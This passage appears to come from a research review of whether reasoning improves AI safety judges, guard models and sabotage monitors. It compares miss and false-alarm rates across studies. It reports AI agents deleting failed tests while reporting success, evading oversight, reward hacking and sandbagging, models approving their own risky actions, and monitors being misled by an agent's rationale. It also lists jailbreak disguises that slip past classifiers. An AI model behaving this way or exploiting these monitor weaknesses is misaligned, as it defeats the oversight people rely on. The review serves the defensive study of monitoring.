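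A lenient judge may still be hard to sway. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 safety judges and found that they could learn from new information but rarely changed an evaluation when the context or the definition of safety departed from what they already treated as safe or unsafe. That rigidity could stop a classifier from accepting a weak excuse, but it could also keep a verdict of "benign" in place after the context has shown that the request is harmful.

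### When a model judges its own actions

Developers sometimes ask an agent to check its own work, for instance to review code it has just written. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how ten models do this in *Self-Attribution Bias*. Each model rated an action in the conversation where it had taken that action, then rated the same action in a fresh conversation where the user presented it. The models tended to rate the action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In one set of tests on insecure code, a model was five times as likely to approve the code when it appeared as the model's own work.

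In the largest shifts, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as the model's own action. Reversals toward a higher risk rating for its own action were five to ten times less common.

Khullar and colleagues measured how well models distinguish working code from faulty code, using tests to establish which code works. When GPT-5 rated its own code in a fresh conversation, the area under the ROC curve was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when GPT-5 rated the code in a later turn of the original conversation, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in a single response. These figures cover code correctness rather than safety, though ratings of risky actions changed in similar ways. The area fell because ratings rose more for faulty code than for working code, so moving the threshold would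 not fully fix the problem.

The bias does not depend on telling the model that it wrote something. Statements such as "you wrote this" changed average ratings by no more than about half a point out of ten. The bias also largely disappeared when Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code presented as its own, with the area under the curve staying at 0.99. A developer who tests a self-checking agent on code from other sources could therefore miss the problem.

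Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned before it rated the harmfulness of code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. Moving the action into a fresh conversation mostly avoids the bias. Even then, a monitor can adopt an innocent rationale offered by the agent it watches, as Arnav, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues (2025) found in *CoT Red-Handed*.

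### Cause or justification

An innocent explanation in a model's reasoning may cause its "benign" verdict, or it may justify a verdict the model would have given anyway. If it causes the verdict, a developer can reduce misses by improving the reasoning or switching it off. If it only justifies the verdict, better-written reasoning would not reduce them.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets two conditions that reasoning must meet to explain a conclusion. The steps must affect the conclusion, and the conclusion must not depend on something unstated. Researchers can test the first by changing a step and checking whether the conclusion changes.

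Yong and Bach's results suggest that the excuses in self-jailbreaking partly cause compliance and partly justify a leaning the model already had. At the last word of the prompt, before s1.1-7B had written any reasoning, its internal state already leaned strongly towards compliance, while that of the original chat model leaned towards refusal. The excuses then moved it further towards compliance. Yong and Bach also cite an earlier finding that reasoning models become much safer when researchers prevent them from reasoning, so the reasoning itself seems to contribute to compliance. But the rewriting experiment measured internal scores, not how often the final answer changed. The retrained model also often wrote an excuse and still refused, so an excuse alone is not enough to produce a harmful answer.

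Another approach is to check how much is already settled partway through the reasoning. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal state at that stage, and they could predict whether the final answer would be safe. This is consistent with the model having already decided, but doesn't prove it. The early steps may make certain later steps likely, so the outcome can be predictable early even if it still depends on those later steps.

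Other work finds that models sometimes settle on an answer before reasoning and sometimes during it, depending on the task. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) builds on evidence that, on some reasoning tasks, the answer is fixed before the reasoning begins. One test gives the model reasoning that contains a mistake. If the model still gives the right answer, the written steps did not determine it. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Reasoning reduced sycophancy overall but sometimes hid it behind a justification made up afterwards. The tendency to agree developed during the reasoning and was not fixed by the prompt.

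Even when the reasoning is sound, the answer may not follow it. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a method for bounding the probability that a model's answer will break a rule, given the reasoning it has written. When two models had concluded in their reasoning that they should refuse a toxic request, the method rated the answer risky in 5.8% and 3.0% of cases. When their reasoning contained a secure draft of a program, it rated the final code risky in 22% and 49% of cases. A classifier's label is more like a refusal than a program, so it will probably follow the reasoning most of the time. That wouldn't prove that the reasoning caused the label, since an earlier inclination toward that label could have produced both.

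*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on safety judges. The researchers had three models label 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe, and in some runs they added a sentence about what the scores would mean for the model being judged. Without that sentence, a version of DeepSeek-R1 labelled 33.1% of the subtly harmful responses to one set of prompts as unsafe. This fell to 23.3%, the largest drop in the study, when the instructions said that high scores would lead to the judged model's release to millions of people. Unsafe verdicts fell or stayed the same in 58 of the 72 combinations of judge, response type, test set and added sentence.

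The judges usually raised fewer false alarms on good responses too, which suggests that their threshold for calling a response unsafe had shifted. The effect was smaller and less consistent on openly harmful responses. A keyword search of 4,560 reasoning texts from DeepSeek-R1 found no mention of the consequences described in the added sentence. The search could have missed an unusual paraphrase, but the reasoning evidently left out something that affected the verdict. A developer who read only the reasoning would have seen ordinary arguments about the response, without learning why the judge had become more lenient.

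Models trained as guards may depend on their reasoning even less, since the guard model that Na tested rarely changed its verdict when it reasoned again. Yong and Bach's rewriting method could show whether missed attacks result from the classifier's reasoning. A researcher would take attacks that a classifier first described as suspicious and then labelled benign, replace the sentence that gives the innocent explanation, and count how many verdicts changed to "harmful".

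## Does reasoning help detect harmful prompts and jailbreaks?

Some developers train guard models to reason, hoping they will catch disguised harmful prompts that ordinary classifiers miss. These models score well on public benchmarks. But most published scores are F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, and many comparisons are between a reasoning guard and an older model with different training data. When researchers change only the reasoning, the benefit is usually small and sometimes disappears.

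### How developers train a guard model to reason

Public safety datasets contain prompts and labels but no reasoning, so researchers usually have a stronger model write it. For *GuardReasoner* (2025), Liu, Gao and colleagues gave GPT-4o each prompt, the chatbot's answer and the correct labels, and asked for the steps that lead to those labels. This produced about 127,000 examples with 460,000 steps in total. They then fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to write both the reasoning and the labels from the prompt and answer alone.

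The last stage focuses on hard cases. The guard judges each training example several times, with some randomness, and the researchers keep the examples it got right in some runs and wrong in others. They then train it to prefer runs that ended in the correct labels over runs that didn't. Examples the guard got wrong more often than right count for up to 20% more, and those it got right more often count for up to 20% less.

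The teacher model, GPT-4o, receives each example's label before it writes its reasoning. If the example is a harmless question about the history of bombs, GPT-4o sees the label "unharmful" and explains why the question is harmless. The guard learns from these explanations to argue for one side, but in use it has no label to indicate which side to argue for. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, criticise this method because the guard never practises weighing both readings, and they train their own guard to argue for each before it decides. The hard-case stage doesn't provide this practice either. It shows the guard a good and a bad argument about the same example, but neither argument has to consider the other side.

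### Where GuardReasoner's lead comes from

Liu, Gao and colleagues tested their guard model on 13 benchmarks: six for detecting harmful prompts, five for detecting harmful answers and two for recognising refusals. The largest version averaged an F1 of 84.1, 20.84 points above Llama Guard 3 8B. The researchers report that it beat GPT-4o with reasoning by 5.74 points, though the averages in their results table give a difference of 5.47.

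Beating Llama Guard 3 is weak evidence that reasoning helps, because guards that output only a label beat it too. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that one of them, Roblox Guard 1.0, caught 83.6% of harmful prompts, while Llama Guard 3 caught 63.4%. On the five sets of chatbot answers that Liu, Gao and colleagues used, Roblox Guard's average F1 was 81.4 and GuardReasoner's was 81.2.

A fairer test uses the same base model and the same source data, with and without reasoning. Liu, Gao and colleagues ran this comparison before adding the hard-case stage. The table shows average F1.

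| Model size | Prompts, labels only | Prompts, with reasoning | Answers, labels only | Answers, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 70.7 | 78.6 | 78.0 | 78.5 |
| 3B | 78.1 | 80.0 | 66.8 | 79.3 |
| 8B | 66.1 | 80.4 | 79.8 | 80.0 |

Reasoning helped in every row. Without it, however, the 8B model did worse on prompts than the 1B model, and worse than an 8B model trained on only one of the four source datasets (74.3), so something besides the lack of reasoning probably lowered its score. With reasoning, the 8B model gained 15.9 points overall, mostly from recognising refusals, where its F1 rose from 56.6 to 89.6. It gained only 0.3 points on harmful answers.

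F1 can also hide misses. One of the six prompt sets, from HarmBench, contains 239 openly harmful prompts and no harmless ones. False alarms are impossible there, so recall follows directly from F1:

recall = F1 / (2 − F1)

GuardReasoner 8B's F1 of 91.9 means that it missed 36 of the 239 plainly harmful prompts, or 15%. Llama Guard 3, with an F1 of 98.9, missed five, although the reasoning guard had the much better average. Both models start from Llama 3.1 8B, but their training data differ, so reasoning may not be why GuardReasoner missed more.

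Some of the measured errors may be mistakes in the benchmarks. Liu, Gao and colleagues had three people relabel cases where GuardReasoner disagreed with the original label. Under the new labels, GuardReasoner's F1 on prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9, while the score for GPT-4o with reasoning rose only from 78.0 to 81.3. The relabelling favoured GuardReasoner, because people reconsidered only those cases and saw its verdict and explanation as they did so.

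### Changing only the reasoning

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, ran a more controlled comparison at NVIDIA. They trained the same base model on the same dataset, WildGuardMix, either with labels alone or with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 received the correct labels, as the teacher model did for GuardReasoner, but the researchers told it not to mention them and filtered out reasoning that did. The table shows F1 on five sets of prompts.

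| Prompt set | Llama 3.1 8B, labels only | Llama 3.1 8B, with reasoning | Gemma 3 4B, labels only | Gemma 3 4B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 72.4 | 79.3 | 65.7 | 75.8 |
| ToxicChat | 71.7 | 72.5 | 67.2 | 72.7 |
| WildGuard test | 88.5 | 88.2 | 88.3 | 87.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 84.2 | 83.8 | 82.7 | 82.8 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 99.0 | 100 | 99.0 |
| Average | 83.4 | 84.6 | 80.8 | 83.5 |

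Reasoning raises Llama's average only when the OpenAI set is included, and slightly lowers it otherwise. SimpleSafetyTests consists of 100 openly harmful prompts, so an F1 of 99.0 means about two misses. Both models caught all 100 when trained on labels alone.

The benefit may come from training on reasoning rather than from reasoning about each case. Sreedhar and colleagues trained another Llama guard on examples that were half with reasoning and half with labels only, so that an operator could switch reasoning on or off. Its average F1 on prompts was 84.8 with reasoning on and 84.9 with it off. With reasoning off, it also kept its score on the OpenAI set, at 79.6. Long reasoning had no advantage over short reasoning. A guard that wrote a single sentence of reasoning scored 84.2. It took 35% longer per case than one that gave only a label, while full reasoning took 171% longer.

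The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct verdicts and lets it find its own reasoning. They noticed that these guards generally had lower recall for harmful content, which points towards a default to benign. They tried to correct this by penalising misses and false alarms differently, but their best attempt still lowered average F1 by 1.1%. They didn't publish the recall figures, so the size of the drop in recall is unknown.

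In experiments by Islam and colleagues, adding reasoning made guards worse under standard training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on each of three datasets and tested each version on all three. Ordinary reasoning lowered F1 on prompts in all nine combinations, in one case from 81.3 to 52.6. They attribute this to standard training giving every token equal weight. If the target text has 99 tokens of reasoning and formatting and one label token, the label receives only 1% of the training signal.

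They therefore changed the training to average the error separately for the reasoning, the label and the other parts of the output. With this change, the guard with ordinary reasoning beat the original guard without reasoning in seven of the nine combinations. But they never used the new method to train a guard without reasoning, so the improvement could come from the method alone.

Na also reports a controlled comparison on text in which removing the reasoning left accuracy unchanged. In the later work on guards that read images, a 2B model that outputs only a label had an F1 of 79.7 on text answers, compared with 78.8 for a 3B reasoning guard trained on the same data. The reasoning guard scored higher on harmful images, at 70.9 against 65.5. However, its attention to the image was close to zero when it produced its verdict, so Na suspects the difference comes from how well the models process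 images.

### Unfamiliar policies

Reasoning has a clearer advantage when the policy changes after training. Sreedhar and colleagues tested this on CoSA, a benchmark whose policies can contradict what a guard has learned, for example by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in a legal setting. Reasoning raised the Llama guard's F1 from 81.8 to 88.2. The guard whose reasoning can be switched on and off scored 86.5 with it on and 83.2 with it off, so writing the reasoning did help on these cases. Gemma's score rose less, from 81.8 to 83.7, and on a second set of custom policies Gemma did slightly worse with reasoning.

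OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard to reason from an operator's written policy to a label. Anyone can download it, and it comes in two sizes, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test that gave the models several policies at once and counted a result as correct only if the label was right under every policy. The larger version was correct 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for gpt-oss-120b, the general model it was trained from. Both models reason, so the gain came from the extra training.

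OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than its reasoning model, gpt-oss-safeguard. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard had F1 scores of 79.3 and 79.9. Islam and colleagues list 82.2 for ToxicChat-T5-Large, a classifier that was trained on ToxicChat's own training examples and gives labels without reasoning. The two tests may have used different versions of ToxicChat.

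The other limit is the time and compute that reasoning takes. OpenAI runs smaller classifiers first to select what its internal reasoning model checks, so that model can't catch anything the smaller ones miss. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for nuanced subjects, for risks with too few labelled examples, and for uses where speed matters less than a good explanation. The explanations aren't fully reliable, though, since OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content that doesn't reflect the policy. The technical report gives no recall or false alarm rates, so it doesn't show whether the model more often misses harmful content or flags harmless content.

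### Plain, disguised and alarming prompts

Reasoning seems mainly to remove false alarms on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. It is most likely to reduce misses on disguised harmful prompts. It can help little with plainly harmful prompts, because good guards already catch nearly all of them.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested 417 undisguised harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 caught 99% of the harmful prompts and flagged 14% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard, which doesn't reason, caught 96% and flagged 6%. Those rates give a d′ of 3.4 for o3 and 3.3 for Llama Guard, so the two were about equally able to tell the prompts apart. On undisguised prompts, o3 missed fewer harmful prompts mainly because it was readier to flag, with a criterion of −0.6 compared with −0.1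 for Llama Guard.

The gap was much wider on some disguised prompts. The table shows the share of prompts each model flagged when the researchers used five attack methods against GPT-4o.

| Attack | Disguise | Llama Guard | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Another model rewrites the request | 38% | 94% |
| CodeChameleon | The request is scrambled inside a coding task | 39% | 97% |
| DrAttack | The request is split into parts | 66% | 96% |
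| DeepInception | The request sits inside nested fictional scenes | 88% | 99% |
| Crescendo | The conversation escalates over several turns | 95% | 98% |

o3's greater readiness to flag prompts doesn't fully explain its higher detection rate. If Llama Guard's threshold were low enough to flag 14% of the harmless prompts, as o3 does, the bell-curve model used earlier predicts that it would catch a little under 60% of the PAIR and CodeChameleon prompts, still far below o3's rate. But o3 also differs from Llama Guard in size and training, and Xin and colleagues didn't test it with reasoning off, so the remaining gap may not be due to reasoning. o3 did worse than Llama Guard when the AutoDAN attack targeted Mistral 7B, flagging only 23% of the prompts compared with 67%. It cost about one cent and took about seven seconds per case, while Llama Guard took 0.03 seconds.

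The controlled comparisons are less encouraging. Sreedhar and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps most on "harder, adversarial benchmarks", and they include the OpenAI moderation set among these. But Liu, Gao and colleagues list that set as having no adversarial prompts. Of the prompt sets in the NVIDIA comparison, they list only ToxicChat and the WildGuard test as having any. On the WildGuard test, reasoning slightly lowered F1 for both base models. On ToxicChat, it raised F1 by 0.8 points for Llama and 5.5 for Gemma, which could reflect fewer misses, fewer false alarms or both.

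WildJailbreak measures missed jailbreaks and false alarms separately, using 2,000 jailbreaks and 210 harmless prompts written in a similar style. The guard from *AprielGuard* (2025) caught 96% of the jailbreaks but flagged 31% of the harmless prompts. Islam and colleagues' guard also caught 96% but flagged only 7.6% of the harmless prompts, so nearly all its advantage was in having fewer false alarms. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a guard that does similar reasoning in its internal state without writing it out. It missed 66 jailbreaks and flagged 19 harmless prompts, compared with 77 and 16 for Islam and colleagues' guard. Good results on disguised prompts therefore don't seem to require written reasoning.

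*TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guard models and found them vulnerable to prompts encoded with a simple cipher or in Base64, which represents data as a string of ordinary characters. It also found that the ShieldGemma models raised false alarms far more often than they missed harm. In the tests by Lek and colleagues, however, ShieldGemma 2B leaned towards benign, so a guard's lean on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

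The most direct evidence on harmless prompts that sound dangerous comes from Chegini and colleagues, who found that Llama 3 8B raised fewer false alarms when it reasoned, though its misses probably rose by more than its false alarms fell. Alarming words can still mislead a model that reasons, since o3 wrongly flagged one in seven of the harmless prompts in Xin and colleagues' pairs. The harmless prompts that the filters wrongly flagged included a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has changed in recent decades.

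XSTest mixes harmless prompts of this kind with harmful ones that resemble them. Islam and colleagues' reasoning guard flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts and missed 3% of the harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 missed 20% of the harmful prompts and, judging by its precision, flagged about 3% of the harmless ones. The two models had different training data, so reasoning may not explain the difference in misses.

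Training data can greatly change the balance of errors even when the reasoning method stays the same. Islam and colleagues built three guards from the same base model and reasoning method, and tested them on the Aegis 2.0 prompts.

| Training data | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 14.0% | 13.5% |
| WildGuardMix | 7.8% | 38.5% |
| ToxicChat | 26.1% | 12.6% |

The guard trained on ToxicChat missed more than three times as many harmful prompts as the one trained on WildGuardMix, but raised a third as many false alarms. A developer who adds reasoning and changes the training data at the same time can't tell which change made the guard more lenient.

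## Does reasoning help detect sabotage by AI agents?

A guard model judges one prompt or answer, but a monitor may have to judge thousands of an agent's steps, and the only harm could be one edit among many useful ones. OpenAI has found that monitors improve when they reason for longer, though its metric combines misses and false alarms. Studies that report the two errors separately suggest that some apparent gains occur only because the monitor flags more readily. They also suggest that training on labels alone can make a monitor default to "benign" on new kinds of misbehaviour.

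### Long records and ordinary-looking steps

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents had left about 1,300 records, which often ran to millions of tokens, so METR's small team had AI models do much of the analysis, at a cost of roughly $400,000. METR later warned that one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose record it was reviewing.

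Each step may also look like ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to update a set of tests. It deleted one it had failed to convert, then reported the tests as converted. Programmers delete tests for good reasons, so the deletion alone is weak evidence of sabotage. A monitor has to notice that the final report contradicts an earlier step. Reasoning ought to help with that, as it helped some models check an answer against its source in the hallucination tests.

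Misbehaviour is also rare. Zhang found severe cases of agents evading oversight in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and of agents overstating their success in around another 2%. Few of these cases would count as sabotage, so sabotage is probably much rarer.

### Monitors with and without reasoning

In AutoMonitor-Bench, which Yang and colleagues first published in January 2026, the 22 models' miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. The benchmark mostly used models that were fairly cheap to run, because a monitor that reads everything an agent does soon becomes expensive.

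The benchmark includes two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. One reasons before it answers and the other doesn't. Yang and colleagues found that the version without reasoning missed much more sabotage. It also raised fewer false alarms. The table shows how these two and four other monitors ranked among the 22, where 1 is the lowest rate.

| Monitor | Reasons at length | Rank on misses | Rank on false alarms |
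|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | Yes | 16 | 9 |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | No | 17 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | Yes | 7 | 11 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | No | 5 | 18 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Yes | 1 | 19 |
| GPT-oss-120b | Yes | 19 | 1 |

A lower threshold for flagging misbehaviour could explain why the Qwen reasoning model had fewer misses and more false alarms, so the result doesn't establish that reasoning made it better at recognising misbehaviour. The developers also trained the two versions differently, which alone could have moved the threshold. The DeepSeek pair looks more favourable to reasoning, because the two models had comparable miss rates and the reasoning model ranked seven places better on false alarms.

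GPT-5 Mini and GPT-oss-120b are both OpenAI reasoning models, but they tend to make opposite errors. Of all 22 monitors, GPT-5 Mini had the lowest miss rate and one of the highest false-alarm rates, while GPT-oss-120b had the fewest false alarms and the fourth-highest miss rate. Other differences between models can easily outweigh any effect reasoning has on which kind of error a monitor tends to make.

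Monitors differ just as much in which misbehaviour they miss. When asked only for a label, DeepSeek-V3 missed 1% of open safety violations and 33% of the answers that a model had changed to fit a misleading hint. GPT-4o-mini missed 49% of the open violations and 29% of the changed answers. A monitor's average miss rate can therefore hide the fact that it misses one kind of misbehaviour often and another almost never.

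### Asking the monitor for evidence

Yang and colleagues' longer prompt, which asks for quoted evidence, had different effects on different monitors. The table gives the overall rates for four of the models.

| Monitor | Misses, label only | Misses, with quotes | False alarms, label only | False alarms, with quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 25% | 32% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 13% | 41% | 53% |
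| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 7% | 36% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 20% | 39% | 36% |

All four models missed fewer harmful cases when they had to quote evidence, but three of them also raised many more false alarms. Calculated from the error rates, d′ for those three fell slightly, by 0.12 to 0.15, while their criterion moved clearly towards "harmful". Only Qwen3-14B got better at distinguishing harmful cases from benign ones, with its d′ rising from 0.80 to 1.20.

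The required format puts the verdict before the quotes, so a monitor that writes nothing beforehand chooses its label before it quotes any evidence. The quotes can't serve as reasoning that informs the label, so the longer instructions must have made the monitors more inclined to flag sabotage. This result may not apply to a prompt that asks for the quotes first.

Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt had no consistent effect either. GPT-4o-mini's misses fell to 18% and its false alarms rose to 48%, while DeepSeek-V3's misses rose to 22% and its false alarms fell to 35%. Yang and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt mainly reduces one type of error while increasing the other.

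### Giving the monitor more time to reason

In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) listed improving monitors with extra computation at inference time as a subject for future work. OpenAI tested this in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), published that December, by having many models monitor the same agent, GPT-5 Thinking, at varying levels of reasoning effort. Larger and more capable models were generally better monitors, and reasoning models did better at higher effort.

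With o4-mini as the agent, extra effort by the monitor improved monitoring faster when it could see the agent's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and the final answer. This may be because extra effort helps a monitor extract more from what it reads, and a list of actions may contain too little information.

This is the best evidence that a monitor's own reasoning helps, because OpenAI changed the effort and kept the agent fixed. It doesn't settle whether the monitors missed less. OpenAI scores its tests by G-mean², which is recall multiplied by the share of benign cases that the monitor clears:

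G-mean² = recall × (1 − false alarm rate)

A monitor with 60% recall and 5% false alarms scores 0.57, as does one with 80% recall and 29% false alarms. A rise in the score could therefore come from fewer misses, fewer false alarms or both. The score also doesn't measure performance at a 1% false alarm rate, where Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning hurt their classifiers. Reasoning could raise a monitor's score yet worsen its detection at that rate if it corrects many ordinary errors but leaves a few honest runs with very high suspicion scores.

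The tests also cover much more than sabotage. In OpenAI's 13 evaluations, a monitor predicts properties of an agent's behaviour, including whether it relied on a hint or which steps it took to solve a mathematics problem. Some of these evaluations involve no misbehaviour. Scores were very low on one test, which examined whether agents reason openly about telling users what they want to hear.

OpenAI separately found that agents are easier to monitor when they themselves reason for longer. A smaller agent that reasons more can perform as well as a larger one that reasons less and be easier to monitor, though it uses more computation. Asking an agent follow-up questions about its work also helped, mainly because the monitor could read the agent's new reasoning, which revealed more than its answers did.

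### Training on labels and training on reasoning

Yang and colleagues trained monitors on labels alone, using about 154,000 examples of insecure code, harmful answers and answers distorted by hints. They left out specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole in how someone checks its work, to see whether the training would carry over to it. The table shows results on coding tasks with specification gaming and adds d′ and c. A positive c means the monitor leans towards answering "benign".

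| Monitor | Trained on | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Nothing extra | 49% | 35% | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-4B | Insecure code | 86% | 6% | 0.47 | 1.32 |
| Qwen3-4B | All the examples | 70% | 7% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | Nothing extra | 43% | 47% | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3-8B | Insecure code | 90% | 1% | 1.05 | 1.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | All the examples | 78% | 0.7% | 1.69 | 1.61 |

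After training on all the examples, Qwen3-8B missed far more gaming than before, but it almost never flagged honest work, and its d′ was much higher. Yang and colleagues interpret the higher miss rates as a failure to generalise. The rare false alarms and higher d′ suggest, more specifically, that Qwen3-8B became better at telling gaming from honest work but also came to treat unfamiliar misbehaviour as benign. Under the bell-curve model, a neutral threshold would let it catch about 80% of the gaming instead of 22%, with about 20% false alarms.

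That estimate is rough, because the false alarm rate of 0.7% rests on only a few cases and d′ can mislead when harmful and benign scores have different spreads. Still, this is one of the clearest signs of any monitor defaulting to "benign", and the model learned that default from labels, without any reasoning.

Label training doesn't always push in that direction. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only on questions where a hint had distorted the answer, the model missed very little because it flagged most cases, including between 64% and 93% of the benign ones in each category.

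In 2026, other researchers trained monitors to deliberate before they judge. They wrote a definition that treated scheming as a scale from honest work to the deceptive pursuit of an unauthorised goal. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then applied the definition to records of agents' actions. For each record, it listed its observations, gave the best innocent explanation and the best explanation that assumed misbehaviour, and weighed the two before choosing a score. When the score disagreed with the known label, the researchers had the model try again with guidance based on the label. A second model checked the quality of the reasoning, and the researchers trained smaller open models on up to about 8,700 of the accepted examples.

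Unlike GuardReasoner, the monitors were trained to weigh both readings. They receive only the agent's actions, not its private reasoning, because an agent might learn to write misleading reasoning if it expected a monitor to read it.

The researchers tested the monitors on six sets of tasks not used in training, including sabotage of machine-learning work and misuse of office tools. They measured the area under the ROC curve only where the false alarm rate was at most 20%. On average, a trained version of Qwen3.5 27B did better than its teacher, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and several small commercial models that were given a prompt. Larger commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6 did better still, but cost much more to run. Most of the improvement came from training the monitor to copy the teacher's written reasoning, and reinforcement learning afterwards added little.

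These monitors transferred to new settings better than Yang and colleagues' results would suggest. Reasoning may explain the difference, but the two projects also used different base models, kinds of misbehaviour and measures. The deliberative monitors improved most when records from very different environments were added, so variety in the data also matters. The comparison with untrained models can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the trained monitors had also learned from thousands of labelled records. That would take a second monitor trained on the same records with the reasoning removed. And because the measure averages over false alarm rates up to 20%, a monitor could score well but still have poor recall at a 1% false alarm rate.

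### Why monitors can do better with less to read

*How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* found that monitors often detected sabotage better when they saw less of the agent's record, even though a fuller record contains more evidence. The paper calls this the less-is-more effect. The researchers had agents carry out a normal task and a hidden harmful one in three environments: single coding problems, machine-learning projects and longer jobs as a personal assistant. Monitors then gave each record a suspicion score after reading the agent's actions, its reasoning, both, or selected parts of the record.

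In seven of the eight combinations of monitor and environment, the best approach was to have one model pick out suspicious passages before another judged them. Showing the full record worked best only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the stronger of the monitors, in the personal assistant environment. Monitors that saw only the agent's actions, without its reasoning, did worst in five of the eight combinations.

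The researchers based their explanation on the records, in which agents often wrote openly about the harmful task, sometimes in the exact words of their secret instructions. This openness misled the monitors into treating the task as the user's request, even though the monitors also had the user's real instructions. A model can detect the mismatch more easily when it reads a few passages next to those instructions. Arnav and colleagues had suggested the same cause after observing monitors adopt an agent's own rationale.

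This explanation came after the fact, but it fits the results on length. When monitors read only the agent's reasoning, they caught 61.7% of the subtler sabotage by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning off, and 20.0% with it on. The records without extended reasoning were about a tenth as long. The researchers attribute the gap partly to this length difference, because suspicious signs are easier to find in a short text, and partly to unusually low suspicion scores for the honest records of agents that did not reason at length.

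The agent's extra reasoning still contained useful evidence. In all four comparisons of agents with and without extended reasoning, the best method for catching the agent with extended reasoning outperformed the best method for catching the agent without it. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that agents that reason more are easier to monitor, provided the monitor can pick out the relevant evidence.

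Selecting passages can fail when the model doing the selecting defaults to benign. In the personal assistant environment, the model picking out suspicious passages fairly often judged the harmful task innocent, or made up a justification for it, and so left out the most damning evidence, which the second model then never saw. A monitor's own reasoning can therefore cause the kind of miss that Mao and colleagues found in chatbots, where the model reinterprets something alarming as benign.

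The effect was weaker for the more capable monitor. But the records in these experiments were only 1,000 to 40,000 tokens long, which is short compared with the ones METR had to review. Stronger monitors might have the same problem with much longer records.

### Monitors that flag too much

Many monitors instead raise too many false alarms. According to Yang and colleagues, *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that monitors can be systematically oversensitive and that verdicts depend strongly on the monitor model. In AutoMonitor-Bench, two Llama 3.1 models raised the most false alarms. Even the four monitors that were also tested with quotes flagged about a third or more of the honest cases when asked only for a label.

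Training can teach a monitor to exaggerate. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained models to question another model and look for hidden bad behaviour. When they rewarded the auditor for how concerning its findings were, it learned to manufacture alarming ones. When they rewarded it for detecting planted behaviours, it announced conclusions it had not established. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model, but they still had to include models without hidden bad behaviour to keep false positives low. Unlike an auditor, a monitor reading a finished record can't provoke the behaviour it reports, but it would have a similar incentive to raise alarms if it were rewarded only for catching harm.

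In the most recent large test, Hall and Thompson compared five auditors, including GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, on METR's collection of agent records, which human reviewers had labeled. At a 5% false alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on the measure of its success, and around 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides its ability. In one case of reward hacking, the agent had written openly in its reasoning about tampering with its grader, and every auditor flagged it.

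OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report from November 2026, appears to describe the same study. It reports a 98% detection rate for reward hacking by GPT-5 and says that auditing at scale would produce about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 correct detections. At that ratio, 40% of flags would be correct.

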